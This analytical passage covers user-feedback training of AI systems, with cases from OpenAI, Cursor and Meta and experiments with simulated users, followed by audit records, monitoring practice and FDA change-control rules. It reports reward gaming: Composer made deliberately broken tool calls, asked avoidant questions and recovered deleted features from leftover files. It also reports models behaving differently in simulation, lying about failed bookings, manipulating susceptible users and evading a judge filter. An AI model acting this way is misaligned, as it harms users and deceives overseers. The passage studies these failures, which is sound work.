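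OpenAI knows first-hand what it added, which tests it ran, what its testers reported and when it reversed the update. It is much less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that changes that had each looked beneficial may together have produced the sycophancy. OpenAI believes that these changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift. It also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Neither of OpenAI's statements reports an experiment that removed only the ratings reward, so they don't establish that the ratings alone caused the sycophancy.

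A numerical example shows how an added reward could have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the total is the main score plus $w$ times the thumbs score, the candid answer has the higher total when $w$ is below 0.4. Above 0.4, the flattering answer does, even though its main score is still 0.2 lower. OpenAI hasn't said what weights it used.

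Later research supports a mixed explanation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people had compared answers. They measured how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right, so people don't always prefer flattery.

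But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because its votes come from people using the models for their own purposes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that putting a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. This makes it more plausible that memory contributed in April 2025, although they didn't test the version of GPT-4o in use then.

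### Cursor's five-hour loop

OpenAI added user ratings to an occasional update, while Cursor built a continuous process around user reactions. Its Composer model edits files and runs commands for programmers. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor retrains it on live use:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
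2. Cursor's software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. Cursor adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. The new checkpoint takes a set of tests, including Cursor's own CursorBench, and Cursor releases it if it shows no significant decline.

The cycle takes about five hours. Run continuously, it would produce about 1,750 checkpoints a year, far more than a yearly audit could examine. Cursor has a technical reason to keep the cycle short, because the method works best when the data come from the same version that is being trained. With older data, training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. But if each test only rules out a significant decline, small losses can add up over many releases, as in the simulated approvals of diagnostic software.

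In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the test or any margins of error. They also don't explain how long an edit had to stay in the code to be counted or how the software recognised dissatisfaction.

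Interpreting the improvement is probably harder than ruling out chance. If 70% of edits had stayed before and the rise was relative, the new figure would be 71.6%, and a test with about 13,000 independent edits per version would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cursor handles far more edits than that. But the first two measures are probably close to the reward itself, so they show that training raised what it aimed to raise. Users may also have complained less because they waited less, even if the code didn't improve.

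The two faults that Cursor found in its reward are more informative. Composer uses tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and the model has a 20% chance of succeeding at a hard task. A real attempt then has an expected reward of −0.6, while a deliberately broken call removes the attempt from the data and avoids the penalty. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. This is a selective-labels problem in which the model affects which of its attempts get labels. Cursor fixed it by counting broken calls as bad outcomes.

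The second fault was that Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Good programmers ask questions too, but the reward did not penalize further questions, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward. Tab had also earned zero for doing nothing, but Cursor wanted Tab to do nothing when its confidence was low.

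Cursor trains Composer mostly on simulated programming tasks before it uses live feedback. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that live training is still inefficient and can only improve a model that is already good, since people won't use a bad one. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies Cursor's computing infrastructure, says that a model can try the same simulated task 16 or 128 times and the results can be compared, whereas a live user provides one attempt. A failed attempt wastes some computing time in simulation but wastes the user's time in live training. Cassano says that Cursor looks for signs that the user was "happy or sad", but declines to describe the reward further.

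Cursor's later announcements give little evidence about whether the live loop kept working. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reported new faults in training on simulated tasks. Cursor had deleted features from programs and rewarded the model for rebuilding them, but staff using automated monitoring tools found that the model sometimes recovered the missing information from leftover files. In July, Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* introduced a model that Cursor had trained with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including real interactions between programmers and AI agents. Neither announcement updates the A/B figures. Cursor became Grok Build at the end of November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

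### Experiments with simulated users

A company can't ethically test on vulnerable customers whether its reward would lead a model to encourage drug use, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to play the users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to simulated users, another language model rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the model on those with especially good or bad ratings. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

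The researchers designed four situations in which a harmful answer could earn a good rating, and the model learned to give such answers in all of them, usually within a few rounds. It encouraged people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence, and agreed with extreme political views. It left out the risks when people were unsure about doing something harmful. When a booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and rated the lie highly. The larger Gemma-2 models also became more harmful under this training.

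At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, which isn't realistic. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of such users to 2% in the therapy conversations. The model still learned to encourage those users in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart partly from background details, such as signs that a user was easily convinced, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed the explicit signs.

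Such a small share is enough because the model can tell users apart and give each group the answers that group rewards. Harmful answers to even a very small group of susceptible users then add to the total reward. If the model couldn't tell users apart, and a harmful answer gained as much reward with a susceptible user as it lost with any other user, harmful answers would raise the total only if more than half of all users were susceptible.

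In an A/B test, the result would look like an improvement. If harmful encouragement raised the share of thumbs-up from 40% to 90% among the 2% and nothing changed for the rest, the overall share would rise by one percentage point, and a company looking only at that average would release the new version.

One of the two main remedies Williams and colleagues tried was mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the therapy model stayed harmful, though it did better on public safety benchmarks. The benchmarks detected this harm poorly because they test general sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores hardly differed from those before training.

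Second, they had GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and removed harmful ones from the training data. They tried several versions of this filter, and none worked best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model began to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination, which the judge often failed to recognise as harmful. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge recognised most harmful answers, yet the model still became harmful after training only on borderline cases that had passed the filter.

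These experiments show that such a reward can produce targeted harm, but they don't measure how often it does in real products. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and they call one of their four situations unrealistic. They argue that only a small minority of real users need to resemble the simulated ones.

### A randomised test on Meta's chatbot

Han and colleagues tested a milder reward on real users. They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and Meta randomly assigned each user to one version. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

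| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Increase in hearts | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| 95% interval for the increase | – | 1% to 19% | 19% to 37% |
| Fall in helpfulness score | – | 4% | 16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The intervals treat every prompt as independent. Because one person may send many prompts, the true uncertainty is larger, and the 9.7% increase could easily be due to chance. The 28% increase is much less likely to be. The helpfulness scores come from a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' judgments. Han and colleagues say in their summary that training on hearts maintained helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall.

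The third version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the model learned to produce more of them. The farewells were easy to spot but probably explain little of the increase in hearts. If an extra 2.1% of messages contain "bye" and each is twice as likely to receive a heart, hearts rise by only about 2%. Most of the other 26 points presumably came from the more cheerful tone the researchers also observed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

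The farewells are therefore the easier problem for an operator, who can count uses of the word "bye" and lower the weight on hearts, as Meta did when it compared the three versions. It is much harder to tell whether a warmer answer about a failing relationship was better advice. The researchers concede that they lack a good way to inspect subtler changes, partly because users define this reward and nobody at Meta can state exactly what it measures.

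### Do real users expose a bad reward?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training has a built-in protection against reward exploitation. In a simulation, a model that exploits the reward gets a higher score, and nobody objects. Real users want their work done, so each attempt to exploit the reward acts as a bug report. Cassano's experience supports part of this. He says Cursor's model could sometimes detect that it was in a simulated environment and tried tricks there that it didn't use in production.

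However, Jackson and colleagues state that the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want. Both of Cursor's reward faults violated this condition. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so the reward did not reflect any annoyance. In the other case, real use produced the evidence, a falling editing rate, but staff had to look at a measure other than the reward to notice it.

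The GPT-4o case is a more serious problem for the argument because users' first reactions favoured the worse model. Real use revealed the fault within two days of the full rollout, so Cursor is right that live use can expose problems that tests miss. But the A/B test had also involved real users, and a company that retrained automatically on their ratings would have kept making the model worse.

The two products also differ in how easily users can notice bad output. If Composer writes code that doesn't run, the programmer usually finds out, and Cursor receives most feedback within an hour. A user flattered by a chatbot gets no such error message. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025 for signs that the chatbot might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. It found a moderate or severe risk in about 8% of conversations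 about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

In about 0.05% of all conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief that the chatbot had supported. Most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret, so they were unlikely to have given a thumbs-down. People who regretted sending messages drafted by the chatbot were more likely to notice the harm, but many of them may never return to report it. Some users who notice sycophancy stop chatting and use the system only for practical tasks, according to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026). The training data then lacks their ratings of personal conversations, so a larger share of those ratings comes from people who like the flattery.

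This problem can also occur in programming. A security flaw can remain in the code for months after the edit that introduced it was rewarded as a success. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as Composer takes on longer tasks, since users will judge a finished result. That should help with faults visible in the result, but not with those that appear only later.

### What unaudited figures can show

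No outsider has checked the figures from OpenAI, Cursor or Meta. The companies' admissions are still fairly strong evidence, because a company has little reason to invent a failure of its own product. They show that rewards based on user reactions have gone wrong in real systems and that ordinary release tests can miss the problem. These admissions can't establish how often this happens, because a company can publish only the faults it has found and may withhold some of those.

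The reported improvements deserve less confidence. Companies choose which measures to publish, and Cursor gives three percentages without the underlying numbers. These percentages make it likely that the live loop improved something, but they aren't enough to establish the size of the benefit or to compare the model with another company's. Meta published sample sizes and intervals, so readers can see that one of its two increases is weakly supported, but they can't check Cursor's figures in this way.

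Meta also breaks its results down by type of conversation, showing which types people gave more hearts to. But none of the three companies reports results for users who might be especially easy to influence.

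## What organisations monitor and record

An outsider can check a company's account of its model, or of a single decision, only if somebody kept the right records at the time. Suppose a lender refuses a loan in March 2025 and the applicant challenges the refusal in September 2026. The lender logged an estimated default risk of 11%, and staff remember a cut-off of about 10%. The lender refits its scorecard every quarter, so it has replaced the scorecard six times since the refusal.

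### Reconstructing a refused loan

The lender needs seven records besides the score. Each missing one leaves a different question open.

| Missing record | What the lender can no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which weights produced the score |
| Inputs as the model received them | Whether the model had the applicant's correct details |
| Feature code (the program that turns a credit file into inputs) | Whether the lender's software calculated those inputs correctly |
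| Cut-off | Whether the score called for a refusal |
| Human override | Whether a loan officer changed the model's decision |
| Snapshot of the training data | Whether errors or gaps in old loan records raised the score |
| Release approval | Who put this version into use, and which faults they knew about |

Staff may overlook a gap because they can often find a plausible substitute. For example, they can download the applicant's credit file again, but the new file may no longer list credit enquiries from 2024. If their absence lowers the score from 11% to 8%, the lender will wrongly conclude that the March model should have approved the loan.

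Using today's feature code causes a similar error. For example, the March code may have counted four enquiries on one day as four, while today's code counts them as one. The lender then needs the original credit file, the March code and the number the model received. With only the number, it can recalculate the score but can't tell whether "four" was a fair reading of the file.

The cut-off is usually stored in a settings file, which staff can change without changing the model. If the cut-off is now 12%, an application refused in March with a score of 11% appears to have qualified for approval. If the March score had been 9%, the model would have recommended approval, and the lender would have to explain why the loan officer refused the application instead of how the model scored it.

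Only the inputs, the score and any override vary by applicant. The lender can store everything else once per version and link it to each decision through the version identifier. For 100,000 applications with 50 numbers each, the inputs take up about 40 megabytes. The credit files need more space, but the cost of storage is hardly a good reason for a scorecard lender to have missing records.

### Replaying, refitting and explaining a release

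Replaying a decision means running the saved model on the saved inputs. A scorecard is a weighted sum, so the result should match the logged score except for rounding, and a mismatch means some record is wrong or missing. The lender can check for mismatches before anyone complains by replaying a random sample of decisions. If it replays 300 and all of them match, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its decisions would fail the test.

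A matching replay confirms what the model did, but not whether it was trained on sound data. To investigate that, an auditor can retrain the model with the saved data, code and settings, then retrain it without suspect records to see whether the refusal becomes an approval. Retraining is a poor substitute for a saved model, though. A simple scorecard usually comes out the same each time, but neural networks such as Yan and colleagues' image classifiers can differ even when trained on the same data. A lender that deleted its March neural network and trained another might reach a different decision about this applicant.

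Neither exercise can show why people released a version. Suppose that tests in February 2025 found that the new scorecard overstated the risk of self-employed applicants. A manager approved it anyway, on condition that a loan officer review every refusal of a self-employed applicant. If the applicant is self-employed and nobody reviewed the refusal, the lender broke that condition, even if the replay matches and the training run reproduces perfectly. The only evidence of the condition is what the manager wrote down when approving the scorecard.

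*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording approvals and exceptions in the same dated log as training runs and releases. The entry for each approval would give the person responsible, the reason, the version and any conditions.

### Records for a hosted language model

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its advice, and the bank's underwriters later judge the recommended product unsuitable for the customer's income and risk. The bank has to find out which version of the chatbot was running at the time, what instructions and settings it had, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many organisations, staff would have to piece this together from training logs, settings files and emails.

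If a provider hosts the model, the bank should save the following for each reply:

- the whole prompt, including the standing instructions and the earlier messages in the conversation
- the settings, such as the amount of randomness and the maximum length
- the text of any documents that the software retrieved, since a page of mortgage rates may have changed by the time of the complaint
- the version identifier that the provider returned, which may be more specific than the name the bank requested
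- the reply itself

The reply is especially important because the bank can't save a copy of the provider's model. Facchini's audit showed that a hosted model can disappear within a year. A bank that receives a complaint after 18 months may therefore be unable to rerun the model.

Even if the model is still available, identical inputs may produce a different reply, which Rao and colleagues note is typical of AI systems. Part of the variation is deliberate, because language models choose their words partly at random. The bank can often switch this off by always taking the most probable token, but small differences remain because computers round numbers.

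The order of addition affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A provider's server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the chips add numbers. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding can decide which one the model produces, and the rest of the reply may then differ. This may be why regrouping the prompts changed some replies in Usama and Qadir's open-ended chats.

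A bank learns very little from failing to reproduce its chatbot's bad advice. If the chatbot gives that advice in 2% of its replies to the customer's question, there is a 67% chance that 20 replays won't produce it. The bank would need about 150 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Making a log hard to alter

The applicant also has to trust that the lender didn't edit its records after the complaint. In Ojewale and colleagues' design, each log entry includes a hash of the previous entry. If someone rewrites the February approval in September, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

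Anyone who controls the entire log could rewrite February's entries and then recalculate every later hash. The lender can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party, such as a timestamping service. But a hash chain can't reveal events that nobody logged or entries that were false from the start. The log also shows the order of events but not what caused them. If complaints rise a week after a change to the chatbot's instructions, investigators still have to work out whether the change was responsible.

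Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source program that keeps a log of datasets, training runs, requests and approvals, which suggests that programmers can add such a log without much extra code. The researchers leave open how auditors would use the log and whether it would change how staff behave. They suggest empirical studies of the first question and field experiments on the second.

Programmers' logging habits may not produce the records an applicant needs. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) describes an analysis by Foalem and colleagues of 110 open-source machine learning applications. The code for training models contained the most logging statements, and the code for deploying them contained the fewest. Most of the applicant's questions are about deployment, though banks may do better than open-source projects.

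### The NIST workshops

Rao and colleagues' report for NIST outlines the difficulties organisations face with monitoring. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025, and the team reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme. The report lists workshop attendances of 33, 26 and 157, which add up to 216, but also gives a total of more than 250. Since the participants were invited experts and not a random sample, their comments show what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are.

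The report divides monitoring into six categories.

| Category | What the organisation checks | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Too few reliable answers to test against |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little research on how each changes the other |
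| Security | Whether the system resists attack and misuse | Models that behave differently under observation |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Complicated rules that keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system benefits people broadly | Harms spread too thinly to show up in incident reports |

Rao and colleagues distinguish gaps, which are neglected areas, from barriers, which are known obstacles. Gaps common to all six categories include a lack of trusted standards and poor information sharing between companies. Barriers include cost, a shortage of experts, competitive pressure to release quickly, and the risk that monitoring will violate users' privacy.

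Participants raised more basic questions that remain open, including who should monitor a system, how often, and how monitoring differs from an audit. One asked how to keep documentation up to date as a system changes, which is the lender's problem after six refits. Another doubted whether outsiders could trust a company's checks on its own compliance.

The workshops and papers covered operational and compliance monitoring less than the other categories. Most of the records needed to reconstruct a decision fall under these two categories. Record-keeping may therefore be a neglected part of monitoring, although the counts also depend on whom NIST invited and which papers it chose.

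### What hospitals and engineers report

The best figures on actual practice come from US hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses 2024 survey responses from 2,253 hospitals, a response rate of 51%. Of the hospitals that gave a clear answer about predictive AI, 71% used it within their patient-record systems. The hospitals that used it reported the following checks.

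| Check | At least some models | All or most models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after release | 79% | 58% | 18% |

A hospital can truthfully say that it monitors its AI while leaving many of its models unchecked. By subtraction, only about 3% of hospitals said they did no monitoring after release, compared with 18% that didn't know. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's IT, but only 41% of hospitals made IT staff responsible for evaluating models, and 74% divided the responsibility among several groups. Some of the "don't know" answers may therefore come from hospitals where another department does the monitoring, though an auditor who asked the same person would still not get an answer.

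The last row includes any hospital that evaluated a model at least once after installation, so the 79% may overstate how many keep monitoring their models. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to adjust for differences in size, ownership and region between hospitals that responded and those that didn't. The weights can't correct for the possibility that hospitals with better monitoring were more willing to answer.

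Surveys of engineers are less consistent. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 people in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, and 77% said they monitored their systems. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues found that most models in use were not monitored. These findings could both be right. If ten teams have ten models each, and eight of the teams monitor three of theirs, then 80% of teams do some monitoring but only 24% of models are monitored.

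The 2025 survey recruited 63 people mainly through direct messages on LinkedIn and 28 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. About a third lived in Pakistan. Because the response rate is unknown, the 77% figure is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Respondents often named fairness as a priority, but few reported monitoring it. Only one mentioned tracking model versions, but the questionnaire didn't list this as an option, so that person had to write it in.

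Interviews provide more detail about why records are missing. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) drew on interviews with 18 engineers recruited through professional networks and online forums. A later account of the research, Shankar and Garcia's *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), describes conversations of 45 to 75 minutes about how engineers test, release and monitor models. According to Naveed and colleagues' summary, the engineers relied heavily on manual work and had trouble investigating alerts and tracing rare errors through complicated software. In a separate study by Lewis and colleagues, 20 interviewees pointed to missing logs, measurements and user feedback, which made it hard to reproduce errors in live systems.

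*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic papers, company web pages and other sources. These include eight interview studies with 126 participants and seven surveys with 720, some of them in finance. The review compares the number of sources that report a problem with the number that offer at least a partial solution.

| Problem | Sources reporting it | Sources addressing it |
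|---|---|---|
| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Privacy and control of monitoring data | 10 | 6 |
| Telling real drift from normal variation | 9 | 18 |
| Lack of monitoring standards | 9 | 2 |

Developers have built many drift detectors, but a detector neither assigns someone to respond to an alarm nor records the response. The counts don't measure engineers' opinions, since many of the sources are research papers and monitoring vendors' websites.

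There is little evidence that the tools work. Of the 78 sources that present a tool or method, 45 include no formal evaluation and only nine include a test in live use. Companies often cite customer numbers instead, which don't show how many faults the product catches. Naveed and colleagues' review also lists standardising audit records as an unsolved problem, so two lenders with good logs may still record their decisions in ways an auditor can't easily compare.

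### Reward Reports

Developers often describe a model's purpose, test results and limitations at release in a document such as a model card. Ojewale and colleagues point out that such a document captures only one point in time. For systems that keep learning, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) introduced a document that developers revise throughout the system's life.

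According to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), a Reward Report has six sections. The Optimization Intent section covers how the developers measure performance and how they think the system could fail. The Institutional Interface section covers the outside organisations the system deals with and how it will remain accountable to them. After release, the developers return to the report and compare the system's behaviour with what they expected. They can do this for any system that learns from its surroundings, even if they didn't train it with reinforcement learning.

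Cursor's Composer model shows why this could be useful. When Composer began asking questions to avoid risky edits, Cursor changed the reward. A list of checkpoints would show that the model had changed, but not that Cursor had changed what it rewarded. In a Reward Report, the team could have recorded the share of responses it expected to contain edits, the fall it observed, and why it changed the reward. It would be impractical to revise the report for every five-hour checkpoint, so the team would need to revise it whenever the reward or the intended use changed.

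Reward Reports are a proposal, and their design isn't evidence that companies complete them. They also depend on developers stating their expectations before seeing the results. A team that writes the section on intent afterwards can make any outcome look planned, so an auditor would want each revision dated and entered in a log that the team can't change without detection.

### Personal data in old records

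The records that would help the refused applicant also contain that person's income, debts and missed payments. The GDPR doesn't allow a company to keep personal data longer than necessary, though other laws may require it to keep financial records for a set period. If the lender deletes refused applications after a year, it protects applicants from a later leak but can't reconstruct the March decision in September 2026.

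*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a course on an EU website, advises organisations retiring a system to look for personal data in training sets, input logs, user feedback and backups, and to record what they delete, when, and who authorised it. They should also save a final summary of the system's performance and compliance. The model may itself contain personal data if it has memorised examples. Organisations should protect an archived model as carefully as the original data unless they have checked that nobody can extract those examples.

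Erasure requests affect the three kinds of reconstruction differently. Suppose a former borrower asks the lender to delete a loan record that it used to train the March version. The lender can still replay the refusal with the saved model, but it can no longer reproduce the training run exactly. If it also has to remove the record's influence from the saved model, the replay may change. In either case, the lender can keep the written reasons for the release as long as they don't identify the borrower.

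Deletion also conflicts with a log that nobody can alter. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and edited summaries, and keeping the sensitive details elsewhere under tighter control. The lender can then delete the details without altering the log. A plain hash of something as short as an income provides little protection, because anyone can hash every plausible income and look for a match. The lender should add a secret random value before hashing, and delete that value along with the details.

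### What two versions reveal together

Keeping several versions of a model creates a further risk. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Machine Learning Models*, explain it with averages. If $\mu_0$ is the average of the first $n-t$ records and $\mu_1$ is the average after $t$ more arrive, the average of the new records is

$$\frac{n\mu_1-(n-t)\mu_0}{t}$$

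Suppose a lender publishes the average income of 1,000 borrowers, €40,000, and then an average of €40,020 after one more person joins. A reader needs both averages to calculate the newcomer's income, which is $1{,}001\times40{,}020-1{,}000\times40{,}000$, or €60,020.

Comparing versions of a model can expose the data behind an update. In a membership-inference attack, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. For a loan model, a successful attack could reveal that a person had applied for credit. On a dataset of clothing images, Jagielski and colleagues' attack was right 79% of the time with access to updates and 52% without, which is hardly better than guessing. Half of the test records were in the training data, whereas an attacker looking for a few borrowers among millions of people would find it much harder to be sure.

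The risk was higher when the new data differed sharply from the old, which is also when an operator has most reason to retrain. With a small batch of new data, refitting on the whole dataset exposed less than training on the new batch alone, but with a large batch the reverse was true. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model, gave strong protection at strict settings but only modest protection at loose ones.

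The attacker needs only each version's answers, not its weights. Deleting the March model therefore does not protect against an outsider who queried it in March and saved the answers. A copy that nobody can query adds no risk of this kind, but an auditor who compares versions needs the same access that creates the risk.

### Restricted access, sealed archives and summaries

A lender can limit the risk in three main ways, each of which makes some later questions harder or impossible to answer.

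| Option | What an auditor can still do | What the lender gives up |
|---|---|---|
| **Restricted access:** approved auditors can query the logs and old versions, and the lender records each use | Replay decisions, compare versions and look for patterns | Applicants must trust the auditor, and a thief could still steal the data |
| **Sealed archive:** the lender encrypts the records, and a third party releases the key if there is a dispute | Reconstruct a disputed decision | Nobody can look for patterns across cases, or may notice that records are missing until a dispute begins |
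| **Summaries:** the lender deletes individual records but keeps totals, approvals and version identifiers | Check past totals and who approved each version | Nobody can replay an individual refusal or ask a question that needs different totals |

Restricted access suits a lender that expects regular audits. It would let an auditor discover, for instance, that one version of the model refused self-employed applicants unusually often. The other two options would allow this only if the lender had saved the total refusals for that group.

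A sealed archive protects people better between disputes. If the lender encrypts each applicant's file with a separate key, it can also meet an erasure request by destroying that key and any copies of it, without opening the rest of the archive. The lender should test a few files before sealing them, because a missing feature program is easy to replace in the first month but may be impossible to find after 18 months.

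Summaries are the safest to keep for a long time, although totals for very small groups can still identify people. But someone has to choose the totals in advance. If the lender saves approval rates by sex and by age separately, nobody can later work out the rate for women over 60. A supplier that won't share its logs can provide a limited summary instead. Ojewale and colleagues propose that it publish a signed reference to each log entry, along with the version identifier and hashes. An auditor could then confirm that the lender used the version the supplier had approved, but not that the approval was justified.

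The lender can use the options in sequence. It might keep full records under restricted access for a year, seal them until the period for legal claims ends, and then keep only summaries. Someone would have to unseal the records for the applicant who complains after 18 months, but the lender could still replay the decision.

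## Rules for models that change after approval

Good records can show an auditor that a model has changed, but the laws on whether it must be reviewed again vary by industry and jurisdiction.

| Rules | What prompts a new review | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | A significant change that the maker's authorised plan doesn't cover | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
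| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects a high-risk system's compliance or alters its intended purpose | The provider itself for hiring and credit tools, an outside body for many medical devices |
| US banks | The bank's own judgement of the risk | The bank's staff or a firm it hires |
| New York City hiring tools | The passing of a year since the last audit | An independent auditor |

### A planned change to a patient monitor

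The maker of a medical device must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that alters the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The maker can submit a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) with the device, listing changes it plans to make later. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The FDA describes what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which updates its December 2024 guidance.

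*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the six hypothetical examples in the guidance. One is intensive care software that monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, and its plan for doing so has three parts.

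The *description of modifications* defines the change and its limits. False alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. The maker also states whether updates install automatically and whether every hospital gets the same version.

In the *modification protocol*, the maker describes how it will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or an observed drift. The maker must keep the test data separate from the training data and should generally collect the two at different hospitals. If a new version fails a test because of the planned change, the maker records the failure and doesn't release that version.

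The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, including the risk of bias against some patients.

Suppose the original software detects 90% of unstable patients and the margin is two percentage points. The maker then has to show that the retrained version detects more than 88%. If the two versions disagree on 6% of unstable patients, an update that leaves sensitivity unchanged must be tested on about 1,200 such patients to have an 80% chance of passing. A small company may take years to collect data on that many patients.

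In the FDA's example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker would like to advertise this, but it needs a new application because its plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another example, the maker of ventilator software makes a change that is in its plan, but it also needs a new application because it has to establish the correct answers in a different way from the one it had described. A maker that departs from its plan and sells the device anyway generally breaks the law, and the FDA can have the product seized.

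The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the latest modified one. This helps prevent bio-creep, the slow decline that a series of approvals can allow. A similar rule applies to the many companies that get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the company must compare its own device with the version from before the planned changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version in a new application.

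Some of these requirements also make a device easier to audit. If a device has to carry an identifier, each new version needs a new one. The FDA also recommends that the labelling describe the changes made so far, the data behind them and the current performance. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients who were not in its training data. The developers also had to check that it was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for any subgroup they tested.

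### Few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, found that 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that the researchers found a list of changes in the public documents for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. For more than a quarter of the plans, the public documents therefore lacked at least one of these elements. The FDA reviews the complete plan, and makers may withhold trade secrets from the public documents, so these omissions are evidence of poor disclosure and not necessarily of poor plans.

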